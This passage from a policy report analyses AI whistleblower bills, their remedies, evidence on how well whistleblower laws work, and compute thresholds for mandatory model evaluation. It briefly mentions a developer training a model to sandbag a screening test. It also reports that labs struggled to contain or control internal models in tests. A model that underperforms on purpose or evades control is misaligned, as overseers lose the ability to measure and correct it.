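| All count as back pay | $3.3 million | 200% |

If the shares do not count, the award falls $750,000 short of the engineer's loss, even after doubling. The shortfall grows if the company does well. If the shares had tripled in value by the time of the judgment, and the engineer could have held them until then, the loss would be $4.05 million and the award would cover 22% of it.

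If the engineer were reinstated after 18 months and the shares resumed vesting, the loss would be $900,000, exactly the amount of the doubled salary. But the company would then pay only what it would have paid the engineer for working, plus interest and legal costs, so the doubling would not punish the company. Many people would also not want to return to a company that had fired them, or could not do useful safety work there if their managers no longer trusted them.

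Gitau and colleagues say that a remedy covering 20 to 30% of the real harm is inadequate. Their pay figures alone do not account for so large a shortfall. They cite self-reported data that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57% of it in equity. Doubling the non-equity portion would replace 86 to 112% of the pay lost while out of work. The remedy would fall as far short as they say only if the worker also loses shares that would have vested later, the shares rise sharply, or the company takes back vested shares.

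The law does not settle whether a worker can recover lost equity. Gitau and colleagues think the bill as written would probably let a worker recover vested equity and include unvested equity in back pay or other damages, but they note that courts have often treated the value of lost equity as speculative. In *Shah v. Skillz Inc.*, a California appeals court held that stock options are not "wages". Because that decision interpreted state law, it would not bind a federal court applying the new statute, but a company would cite it.

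Equity is harder to value at a private company because its shares have no daily market price. Sayidali and colleagues point out that employees there often depend on tender offers, which the company arranges and controls, to sell their shares. A company could therefore hurt a former worker by excluding them from a tender offer, even without canceling any of their shares.

The reform groups propose two changes, and a drafter should probably use both. Gitau and colleagues would define back pay to include equity and similar compensation. Sayidali and colleagues would name equity clawbacks as a form of retaliation, which covers shares the worker has already earned. Neither proposal sets the date for valuing the shares or says whether shares due to vest after the worker finds another job count. In the example, the second question alone makes a $1.5 million difference to a doubled award.

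### How SB 53 compares

An employee covered by California's SB 53 can sue without first complaining to an agency. The burdens of proof are almost the same as in the aviation statute, although the developer must show that it would have acted anyway for "legitimate, independent reasons", according to the text on FindLaw. Other legislatures should not copy the clause word for word, because it refers to an activity "proscribed" by the section when it evidently means one that the section protects.

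SB 53 does not double back pay. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), an employee can recover attorney's fees and damages for any harm suffered, and can obtain an injunction. In the example above, damages could be $1.65 million if the court accepted the equity as a loss, or $450,000 if it did not. The employee would receive more under the federal bill in either case. SB 53's main advantage is speed, because a judge can order the developer to stop the retaliation while the case continues.

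Greenberg Traurig also mentions civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. These penalties are for breaches of SB 53's safety and transparency duties, such as making false statements about catastrophic risk. They do not apply to retaliation, and the employee does not receive them.

Employees not covered by SB 53 have to use the state's general whistleblower statute. They generally have three years to sue, and a company that retaliates faces a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, according to Advocate Magazine's *The profound potency of Labor Code section 1102.5(b)*. A worker who wins can recover attorney's fees, but a company that wins cannot.

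### Helping workers while a case is pending

Gitau and colleagues propose that the law presume retaliation if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of a protected report. The employer could rebut the presumption. California adopted a similar rule in SB 497. The presumption would help most when a worker has little evidence except timing, as many do before they see the company's files. It would do less for someone in Beiermeister's position, because OpenAI already has a reason to offer and the dispute would be about whether that reason was sufficient.

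The groups also want injunctions, which would let a worker keep the job during the case. Under the aviation procedure, OSHA can order preliminary reinstatement once it finds reasonable cause, and the company's objection does not suspend the order. The groups overlook this when they describe the bill as giving relief only after the worker has won. However, the statute's enforcement clauses refer only to final orders. In *Bechtel v. Competitive Technologies* (2006), a federal appeals court threw out an injunction enforcing a preliminary order under Sarbanes-Oxley, which uses the same procedure. The groups' proposal would therefore still be useful, and Congress could achieve much of it by stating that courts must enforce preliminary orders.

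Workers on visas need faster help. Many people at frontier AI companies hold H-1B or similar visas that depend on the employer's sponsorship, so losing the job can mean leaving the country. An H-1B worker generally has up to 60 days after a job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave. OSHA also has 60 days to investigate, but that period starts only when the worker files a complaint. The worker may therefore have to leave before the investigation ends, and reinstatement is worth much less to someone who has already moved abroad.

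Gitau and colleagues would treat an employer's withdrawal of immigration sponsorship as retaliation if it was in response to a protected report. A worker who made a credible showing, backed by documents, would get permission to work and protection from removal for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. Their model is the POWER Act, which they call a direct precedent, although Congress has not passed it. Some workers might file weak complaints to stay in the country. Requiring documentary evidence limits that risk, but the Department of Homeland Security would have to judge disputes about AI companies it knows little about.

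### Fines and prison terms

Double back pay may not deter a company with billions of dollars in revenue. Gitau and colleagues observe that a payout of $600,000 would be negligible for a company that spends $6 billion a year on stock compensation. They propose letting the Labor Department fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum fine would be $50 million, more than 50 times the $900,000 award in the example. An individual who retaliated could face a fine of up to $10,000.

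Gitau and colleagues also propose prison terms of up to one year for knowing and willful retaliation, and up to five years if the worker had reported a substantial and specific danger. They expect these penalties to work mainly by deterring managers, with few prosecutions. An existing federal crime carries up to ten years but covers only retaliation against people who give law enforcement truthful information about a federal offense.

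The fine seems better suited to the problem than the criminal penalty. Prosecutors would have to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt, which they could rarely do in disputes like Beiermeister's. The five-year maximum sentence would also strengthen the objection that broad protection makes safety staff hard to manage. A fine based on revenue carries some of the same risk, but the company bears it, and the department could set the amount according to how serious the retaliation was.

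### People who help or refuse

The bill protects a worker who assists a government investigation, but it does not expressly protect one who helps a colleague make a report or one who refuses an unlawful order. An engineer fired for refusing to sign a false test report would have a weak claim unless they had also reported the matter to a supervisor or an agency. Gitau and colleagues would add both protections, which federal employees already have. They would also let outside evaluators sue directly in federal court if the Labor Department was the wrong place for their claim, as it might be for someone the developer never employed.

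## Whether whistleblower laws work, and the case against one for AI

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would send dismissed workers to a Labor Department program that very rarely rules for them. Research on corporate fraud is more encouraging, because employees expose a good share of it and seem to do so more often when the law pays them. But nobody has tested a whistleblower law in a field like AI, where the worst harms have not happened and the conduct that could cause them may be legal.

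### Complaints to the Labor Department

OSHA closed 3,649 retaliation cases in fiscal year 2023, the latest year on its statistics page. It upheld 23 of them, or 0.6%, and dismissed 2,154. Another 868, about 24%, ended in a settlement, which the agency counts as a positive outcome for the worker. Workers withdrew most of the rest.

The AI bill borrows its procedure from the aviation statute. The nuclear statute may be a better comparison in subject matter, because nuclear workers also tend to warn about accidents that have not happened. These are the totals for fiscal years 2018 to 2023:

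| Law | Outcomes | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | 484 | 2.7% | 17% | 68% |
| Nuclear energy | 159 | 1.3% | 27% | 57% |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 803 | 1.1% | 19% | 58% |
| All laws OSHA enforces | 19,003 | 1.1% | 24% | 57% |

The success rate of about 1% is probably less damning than it looks, because companies have good reason to settle strong claims, so the cases that reach a ruling are likely weaker than average. The statistics also don't include settlement amounts. Workers who settled may have received anything from very little to everything they lost.

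The figures leave out complaints that OSHA never opened for investigation. *OSHA Must Protect COVID Whistleblowers Who File Retaliation Complaints*, by the workers' rights group NELP, reports 1,744 complaints related to COVID-19 in the first months of the pandemic. OSHA opened 348 for investigation and dismissed or closed 54% without investigating. The share closed without investigation may be lower in normal times, but the AI bill's procedure also lets the department dismiss a complaint at the start.

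The best account of why workers lose is Moberly's 2007 article *Unfulfilled Expectations*, which examined every Sarbanes-Oxley decision the Labor Department made in the law's first three years. OSHA ruled for 13 of 361 workers (3.6%), and the department's judges ruled for 6 of 93 (6.5%).

Most of these workers lost before anyone considered whether the company had retaliated. OSHA rejected two-thirds of the claims, and the judges rejected 95%, because the worker had missed a deadline or the claim fell outside the terms of the law. When the judges decided whether the report had caused the punishment, workers won 56% of the time, but there were only about ten such cases. At OSHA they won 11% of the time, which Moberly attributes partly to the agency misapplying a burden of proof that should have favored them.

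Some of these problems could recur under the AI bill. A third of the workers who lost before a judge had missed the 90-day Sarbanes-Oxley deadline. Congress later extended it to 180 days, but the AI bill would use 90. Moberly also found that the judges demanded extraordinary specificity and refused to protect workers who had reported fraud in general, rather than securities fraud. Judges could be just as strict with an AI worker who has to identify a "specific" danger.

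The early pattern lasted for some years. By mid-2010 the department had upheld 25 Sarbanes-Oxley claims and dismissed 1,066, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Federal bureaucracy dismisses most Sarbanes-Oxley whistleblower claims*. Lawyers for employers argued that the complaints were weak. The win rate alone doesn't show whether they were right, but the reasons Moberly gives for the losses suggest that many workers never had the merits of their cases heard.

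The AI bill gives whistleblowers a route to federal court, which the aviation statute does not. That route may matter more than anything the department does, particularly since responsibility for retaliation complaints could move. JD Supra reports hints of such a move in OSHA's budget request for 2027.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

The purpose of these laws is to get people to speak, and winning a retaliation claim is only a means to that end. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to find out who first exposed it. Employees did so in 17% of cases, auditors in 10% and the SEC in 7%.

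This supports the claim that insiders catch what official monitors miss. The evidence that legal protection helps is weaker. After Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in 2002, the employees' share fell from 18% to 13%, and Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the law's protections had encouraged anyone to speak.

I would not read too much into the fall, because the auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% over the same period.

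Employees could have exposed as many frauds as before and still accounted for a smaller share. The data also end two years after the law took effect.

Money seemed to make more difference. The False Claims Act lets a person who exposes fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30% of the money recovered. Such suits are especially common in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in healthcare and 14% in other industries. The gap remained when they accounted for how heavily an industry was regulated and how hierarchical its companies were, but healthcare could still differ in some way they did not measure.

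Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, had a better test. They used more than 5,000 False Claims Act suits filed from 1994 to 2012. During that time, three appeals court decisions made suing more rewarding for whistleblowers in some parts of the country but not in others, which let the researchers compare the two. In the affected districts:

- Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more suits.
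- The Justice Department investigated the average suit for 36.5% longer, which suggests that it took the allegations more seriously.
- The shares of suits that the department joined and that ended in a settlement each rose by about 3%.
- The share of whistleblowers who had first reported the problem inside the company did not fall.

These results make it hard to argue that larger rewards mainly attract worthless claims. But the study measured the effect of improving rewards that were already large, and introducing rewards where none exist could work differently. It also could not include complaints that employees made internally and never took to court.

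Chicago Booth describes research by Heemin Lee of Baruch College suggesting that the SEC's award program and similar state laws can also help deter fraud.

All of these studies concern illegal conduct that had usually already cost somebody money. A successful warning about AI might prevent an accident, which no list of exposed frauds would record. The studies make it plausible that AI workers know things outsiders don't and would respond to incentives. They provide much less evidence on whether an engineer would report a danger that broke no law, or whether anyone could tell afterwards that the report had helped.

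### What happens to whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is the only one of these studies aimed at AI policy. It covers 30 cases drawn at random from public lists of notable whistleblowers, spanning 15 industries and the years 1978 to 2020. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation (the range reflects missing information), and 43% to 57% had their careers damaged. At least 87% appeared to have a moral motive, often alongside other motives.

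Famous cases are probably not typical, because an employee whose company quietly fixes the problem and thanks them does not become a famous whistleblower. Beri and Baker acknowledge that they studied only people who spoke up, and mostly people whose reports succeeded, so they cannot show what keeps others silent.

Dyck and colleagues found an even worse record. Of the 17 employees they could name, 14 said they had been fired, quit under pressure or lost responsibilities. Dey and colleagues studied a larger group and reached a milder conclusion. More than a third of their whistleblowers reported being fired, and only 21% reported no retaliation, but the whistleblowers' incomes over the following years were only about 7 to 9% lower than those of similar colleagues.

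That last figure is probably too low for some of them. Dey and colleagues estimated income from the median in each person's neighborhood, which would miss the lost income of anyone who was out of work but did not move. The figure is also a poor guide to losses at frontier AI companies, where a dismissed engineer may lose equity worth several years' salary.

### Evidence from AI companies

There is little evidence about AI workers themselves. *Call on AI companies*, a 2025 campaign statement, reports that many current and former insiders did not know, understand or trust their company's reporting system. One expected that using it would bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. The statement does not report how many insiders the campaigners interviewed or how they found them, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

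A larger survey of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta is under way. AIWI, a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, designed it with Coventry University. The questions cover workers' concerns, the barriers to raising them and the channels available. AIWI has promised a report but has not published results on the survey's page.

Even good results will need careful interpretation. The survey is anonymous, so AIWI has to judge whether respondents really work at these companies, partly by asking questions only insiders could answer. People with a grievance may also be more likely to respond, while the most frightened may not respond at all.

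The companies' policies are easier to examine, if published. In mid-2025, five of the six companies the campaign targeted had not published theirs. One company, unnamed by The Information, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) scored eight companies. All eight received zero for training staff and managers and zero for having an outsider certify the system. Only three received any points for provisions specific to AI safety, such as protecting reports that the company had broken its own safety framework. Some companies may have received zeros because they keep their policies secret, not because they lack them.

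Companies' published policies also have weaknesses. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's reporting channels run through its legal team, which would also defend the company in a dispute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75% for encouraging staff to speak up, but found that its promises contained little detail. xAI's framework protects employees who go to government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". That wording would exclude a danger that might take a year to develop.

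California does not appear to have published any count of workers' reports under SB 53 yet. The attorney general's first annual report is due in 2027.

### Who opposes the bill

Many groups have publicly supported the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and few have opposed it. Twenty-two groups wrote in support, including the Government Accountability Project, the Center for Democracy & Technology and Encode AI, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. No major AI company or trade association seems to have campaigned openly against the bill.

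Companies probably have little to gain from opposing the bill publicly. Few would want to argue that they should be free to fire people who report dangers, especially after the controversy over OpenAI's exit agreements. Companies could still oppose the bill privately or support a weaker one.

The bill may have stalled simply because the committee with jurisdiction over it has other priorities. Grassley chairs the Judiciary Committee, but the bill falls under the Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, so the groups addressed their letter to its chairman, Bill Cassidy. AI incidents so far have also not had the political effect that the Enron scandal did.

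The closest thing to organized opposition comes from older fights over whistleblower awards. In *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act*, written for the legal reform arm of the US Chamber of Commerce, Hutt and Dolinsky (2011) proposed capping awards and giving employees an incentive to report inside the company first. The AI bill offers no awards, so the proposed cap is irrelevant to it, but the argument for reporting internally first could still apply.

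### The objections to a new law

A skeptic could begin by pointing out that most of the leading American developers have their headquarters in California, which already has two whistleblower laws that apply to them. Advocates do sometimes make workers sound less protected than they are. LawAI criticized a draft of California's expert report on AI policy for omitting the state's general whistleblower statute from its account of existing law.

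*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gave a good example of what the law missed: a company might release a model without following its own safety protocol, which could be dangerous but legal. SB 53 now makes large developers follow the frameworks they publish, but it still leaves gaps, including unforeseen dangers, where insiders are most useful. State protections would also be a poor substitute if Congress preempted them.

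Whistleblowing could also expose secrets, since a report might contain a company's most valuable research or explain how to get past a model's safeguards. Congress has faced this problem before. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts whistleblower provisions in more than fifty federal statutes, some of which cover private companies with secrets to protect. The AI bill limits the risk by protecting reports to officials but not to the press.

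But officials can be hacked, and an office that collected warnings about the most capable models would be an attractive target for foreign spies. Beri and Baker recommend strong cybersecurity to protect whistleblowers' identities. The same precautions should cover the technical details they report. It would help if workers could first describe a problem in general terms and hand over sensitive details only when an official with secure facilities asked for them.

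Some disgruntled employees would probably misuse the law. At least a third of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied seemed to hold a grudge, and five of the 17 named employees in Dyck and colleagues' sample had brought wrongful dismissal suits. But a grudge does not make a report false, and many of these people also had moral motives. Employees who have been treated badly may also be less afraid of losing their managers' goodwill.

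Case counts under existing laws suggest that a law covering only AI developers is unlikely to produce a large number of complaints. In fiscal 2023, OSHA opened 106 cases under Sarbanes-Oxley, which covers publicly traded companies across the economy, and 13 under the nuclear statute. It opened 2,309 under the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which covers most private employers. The AI bill's broad definition of an employer could push its case count toward the higher figure, which is another reason to narrow the definition.

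The objection about internal secrecy is harder to answer. If researchers could take anything they learn to a regulator, executives may share information with fewer researchers. Safety staff would then know less, which would make both the company's decisions and any warnings worse. Dey and colleagues found that higher rewards did not make employees less likely to report internally, but neither they nor the other studies measured whether managers shared less with employees.

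The effect may be limited, because companies need safety researchers to see test results in order to release models, and they already restrict access to protect their secrets. It also depends on the law. Under SB 53, a company could reduce the number of specially protected people by making fewer people responsible for critical safety incidents, but it could not do this under the federal bill.

I think the strongest objection is that a protected report may go to an agency that can do nothing with it.

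At least 40% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied had doubted that anyone would act on their information. The SEC struggles to handle its tips despite having clear powers and a long-established program. It received about 24,980 tips in fiscal 2024, and critics say only 30 to 50 employees sort through them. An AI office would get far fewer, but each might need a reviewer who understands both the model and the danger. CAISI has some of that expertise but cannot order a company to do anything.

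Supporters can reply that a report has some value even without an order. An official who learns of a dangerous flaw can warn other agencies, question the company or tell Congress that the law needs changing. The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues similarly describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. This is a fair defense of a modest law, but it will not reassure a worker who risks a career to stop a particular release. A drafter should therefore at least name an office to receive reports, fund technical staff for it and require it to reply.

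### Whether to pay whistleblowers

The SEC's program is the usual model for cash awards. A person whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10 to 30% of the money collected (Debevoise, *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers*, 2026). Total awards vary widely from year to year, and fell steeply to $60 million in fiscal 2025.

Awards could make up for losses that a retaliation claim does not cover, such as lost income when other companies are reluctant to hire a known whistleblower. Dey and colleagues estimate that a False Claims Act whistleblower can expect about $140,000, well above the income they found such people lost. Beri and Baker favor paying AI whistleblowers a higher percentage than the SEC pays, because AI workers give up such lucrative careers.

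But these awards are a share of a penalty, so a worker who reports a danger that breaks no law, the worker whom existing law protects least, would get nothing. Even when a company breaks the law, the penalty may be too small for an award to cover what the worker could lose. For each violation, SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, so an award on the SEC's scale would be at most $300,000. Daniel Kokotajlo put roughly $2 million in equity at risk, which was 85% of his family's net worth, according to AIWI.

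A government could instead pay fixed sums for useful warnings, whether or not anyone broke the law, but an official would have to put a price on an accident that did not happen, and workers would have little idea in advance how much they might receive.

Awards could also distort behavior. A worker paid a share of the fine might earn more by waiting until the violation had grown. Outside auditors and employees whose job is to find dangers could earn far more by reporting them to the government than by getting them fixed. Beri and Baker suggest that people already paid to find problems should perhaps not qualify on equal terms. They also mention the worry that money weakens moral motives, and describe the experimental evidence on this as conflicting.

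The evidence from fraud cases is good enough that Congress should not dismiss awards. They would fit best with a law that places clear duties on developers, such as not deceiving evaluators, and backs those duties with large fines. Without such duties, an award program would have little to pay out, and most of the law's benefit would come from protecting workers against retaliation. Beri and Baker themselves warn that introducing a very generous program all at once could give companies a reason to resist audits, and suggest expanding it gradually.

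## Deciding which AI models must be evaluated, and at what stage

A mandatory evaluation law has to define which models it covers and when testers must have access to them. The AI Risk Evaluation Act and the FRONTIER Act both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a developer doesn't comply, the AI Risk Evaluation Act bans only the release of its model. Recent disclosures cast doubt on both the compute threshold and the focus on release. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less compute than the threshold, and Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than any they have released.

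### What a threshold can measure

Legislators have mostly based thresholds on training compute because a developer can estimate it before training starts. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*.

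Compute does well on the first two criteria and worse on the third. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, recalls estimating that the Claude Opus 4 models were trained with about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and now thinks that several of them used fewer than 10²⁶. If a careful outsider's estimate can fall on the wrong side of the legal threshold, a regulator will need the company's own records.

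Revenue and spending are easier to check, and using them exempts small companies, but they provide no information about a particular model. Measured capability is closest to what the law is meant to address, but someone has to test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. Letting an official designate models, as the NSA director may under the June executive order, makes it possible to deal with surprises, but only if the official knows that the model exists.

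The EU's AI Act combines several of these methods. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, but the developer can argue otherwise, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The FRONTIER Act combines compute with money. It defines a frontier developer much as SB 53 does, but a developer's further duties depend on its gross revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months, including those of its affiliates:

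| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; yearly outside audit |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed verifier |

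Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, argues in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte that tying coverage to research spending keeps the bill from covering startups. The spending thresholds do this well, and the revenue thresholds add little protection because few small businesses spend $1 billion on AI. The revenue thresholds would also leave a laboratory that had spent $12 billion on research and sold almost nothing in the lowest tier, with no required framework or audit, however capable its model was. Congress could remove the revenue condition with little loss of protection for startups.

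Other legislators have set quite different financial thresholds. The House discussion draft of June 2026 used revenue of more than $500 million, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. SB 53 applies the same figure to annual revenue, although a California Assembly committee had earlier proposed $100 million. New York's RAISE Act, as introduced in the State Senate, used the cost of compute instead, at more than $5 million for one model and $100 million in total. These differences suggest that nobody has a strong reason for choosing any particular number.

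### Anthropic's disclosure

Kaplan's article of December 4, 2026 provides the best available test of the compute threshold. According to Kaplan, Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN notes that Anthropic has since clarified that this count includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. The clarification matters because SB 53, in the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, and the FRONTIER Act both count reinforcement learning toward the total.

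Anthropic would probably still count as a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough. Nesov points out that "most" is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having exceeded it. But many of the bills' requirements apply to each model separately. Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, Anthropic could release a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations without any evaluation. The FRONTIER Act would not require Anthropic to publish a report on that model or cover it in its safety framework.

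The threshold's defenders can reply that it still covers each company's largest model, which is probably also its most dangerous. That is reasonable for now, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But the defense depends on the largest model staying well ahead of the others, and a law would include no means of detecting when that stopped being true.

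The obvious response is to lower the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs, as a draft bill written by Anthropic would do. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, objected in October that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In late November he added that the leading models were about 100 times above the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison, because it puts most of the year's Claude models less than ten times above it. The concern about startups is still fair if the threshold is the only condition.

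### How efficiency gains defeat a fixed threshold

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. To measure this, researchers have to compare models that took different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and fitted this equation:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. This puts all the models on one scale, so the researchers can compare how much compute a given capability level required at different times. They estimate that the requirement falls about sixfold a year.

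Suppose a developer trained a model in January 2026 with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, five times the legal threshold. After t years, another developer could match it with 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ operations:

| Date | Compute needed for the same capability | Above 10²⁶? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 5 × 10²⁶ | Yes |
| January 2027 | 8.3 × 10²⁵ | No |
| January 2028 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | No |
| January 2029 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | No |

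An equally capable model drops below the threshold after about 11 months if efficiency improves sixfold a year, or about 18 months if it improves only threefold. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would help, but at the sixfold rate each tenfold reduction keeps such a model above the threshold for only about 15 more months.

The example is less precise than the table makes it look. Ho and colleagues treat capability as a single number, which they acknowledge is a simplification. Claude models, for instance, did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted. The compute needed for a particular dangerous skill, such as helping with a pathogen, could fall faster or slower than the average. A company's discoveries may also take time to reach its competitors.

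A fixed threshold can also end up covering too many developers. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that more developers could cross SB 53's threshold as computing improves and investment continues. If a law is meant to cover only the few most advanced companies at any given time, its threshold needs to rise. But if it is meant to cover models that could help kill 50 people, which is the purpose the bills describe in their accounts of catastrophic harm, the threshold needs to fall unless society's defenses improve as quickly as the models do.

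### Who can change the number

Under the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the Secretary of Energy may propose a new definition, but it takes effect only if Congress enacts a joint resolution approving it. That requires the approval of both chambers and normally the president's signature, so changing the definition is about as hard as passing a new law. The bill's drafters did foresee the problem and required the secretary to send Congress a plan within 360 days that accounts for "ongoing improvements in algorithmic efficiency".

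The FRONTIER Act lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The same clause requires the official to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the compute figure. It also requires a review at least every two years. At the rate in the example, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 36-fold in two years.

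The sponsors may not want a regulator to expand its own reach, which is a legitimate worry. Congress could address this by letting the under secretary lower the threshold only after a delay, during which Congress could vote to stop the change.

California's Department of Technology can only recommend that the legislature make changes. Its first report is due by January 1, 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. Kaplan's figures point to an obvious topic for that report.

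### Thresholds based on capability

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed using pretraining loss, a measure that lies between compute and capability. It shows how badly a model predicts text at the end of the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on loss, and to cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. These limits could also trigger evaluation. A more efficient training method lowers the loss for a given amount of compute, so a developer could not avoid evaluation just by using less compute. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Tenobrus, who works at METR, calling the measure "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

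Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems and write code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Regulators would also have to make every developer measure loss on the same text.

Testing directly for dangerous skills avoids this problem. A Frontier Model Forum report describes a type of study that compares how often novices succeed at the steps of a simulated biological attack with and without a model's help. But such a study is far too slow to use on every model that might be covered. METR's evaluators also find that measurement is becoming harder (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, November 2026). And a developer that wanted to avoid an evaluation could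 train its model to do badly on the screening test.

A drafter would do better to combine these methods than to look for a perfect one. The law could require developers to register any model above a low compute threshold, use quick tests to determine which registered models need a full evaluation, and let an official add models that both methods missed. A spending threshold would protect startups. California's SB 27, introduced in December 2026, has some of this structure. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, write in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) that it would cover developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past year. These conditions largely answer Sacks's objection, but they would miss a company that cheaply copied a dangerous model.

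### Before training and before release

The federal bills attach different duties to different stages:

| Stage | AI Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Duty to participate begins | Company becomes a frontier developer |
| Internal use | Duty continues, but no ban | Large developers' frameworks must cover the decision |
| Deployment | Ban, unless the developer has complied | Developer publishes a report before or at release |
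| After deployment | Duty continues | Yearly audits and ongoing assessment for the higher tiers |

A rule that applies before training can only require plans and information, because there is no model to test yet. The AI Risk Evaluation Act applies at this stage because it defines a developer to include a person "taking steps to initiate a training run". That person must participate in the Energy Department's evaluation program and hand over materials on request. The department could therefore ask for the training data and the model's design during training and prepare suitable tests.

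The ban on deployment is narrower. Nobody may deploy a covered model without first meeting these duties, but the bill defines deployment as releasing, selling or providing access to the model "outside the custody of the developer". A company that uses a model only for its own work has therefore not deployed it. The company must still participate, and could be fined for refusing, but it does not have to wait for any test before using the model.

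The bill bans release only if the developer isn't participating or hasn't supplied what the department requested, and it sets no waiting period. So a cooperative company could apparently release a model while testers were still examining it. Congress could set the department a deadline for finishing its tests and require the developer to hold the release until then.

The definition may also miss chatbots that customers use over the internet. The model stays on computers the developer controls, so the developer could argue that it has not provided access outside its custody. A court would probably disagree, but the FRONTIER Act is clearer because it covers making a model "available" to a third party for use. It also excludes access given mainly for evaluation, so sending a model to testers does not count as deploying it.

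Testing shortly before release has the advantage that the model is nearly finished. An evaluation straight after pretraining would miss whatever reinforcement learning added. But by the time a model is finished, the company has usually announced or at least planned its release, and any delay is expensive.

### Internal use

Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, November 24, 2026). The companies have had trouble containing or controlling these models in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

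A law that required evaluation only at release would not cover a model that a company used only internally. It could even encourage the company to keep its most worrying model unreleased and go on using it without an evaluation.

Other disclosures support Axios's account of how large the gap has become. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an earlier unreleased model, Model 2, that scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for the company's Mythos 5.

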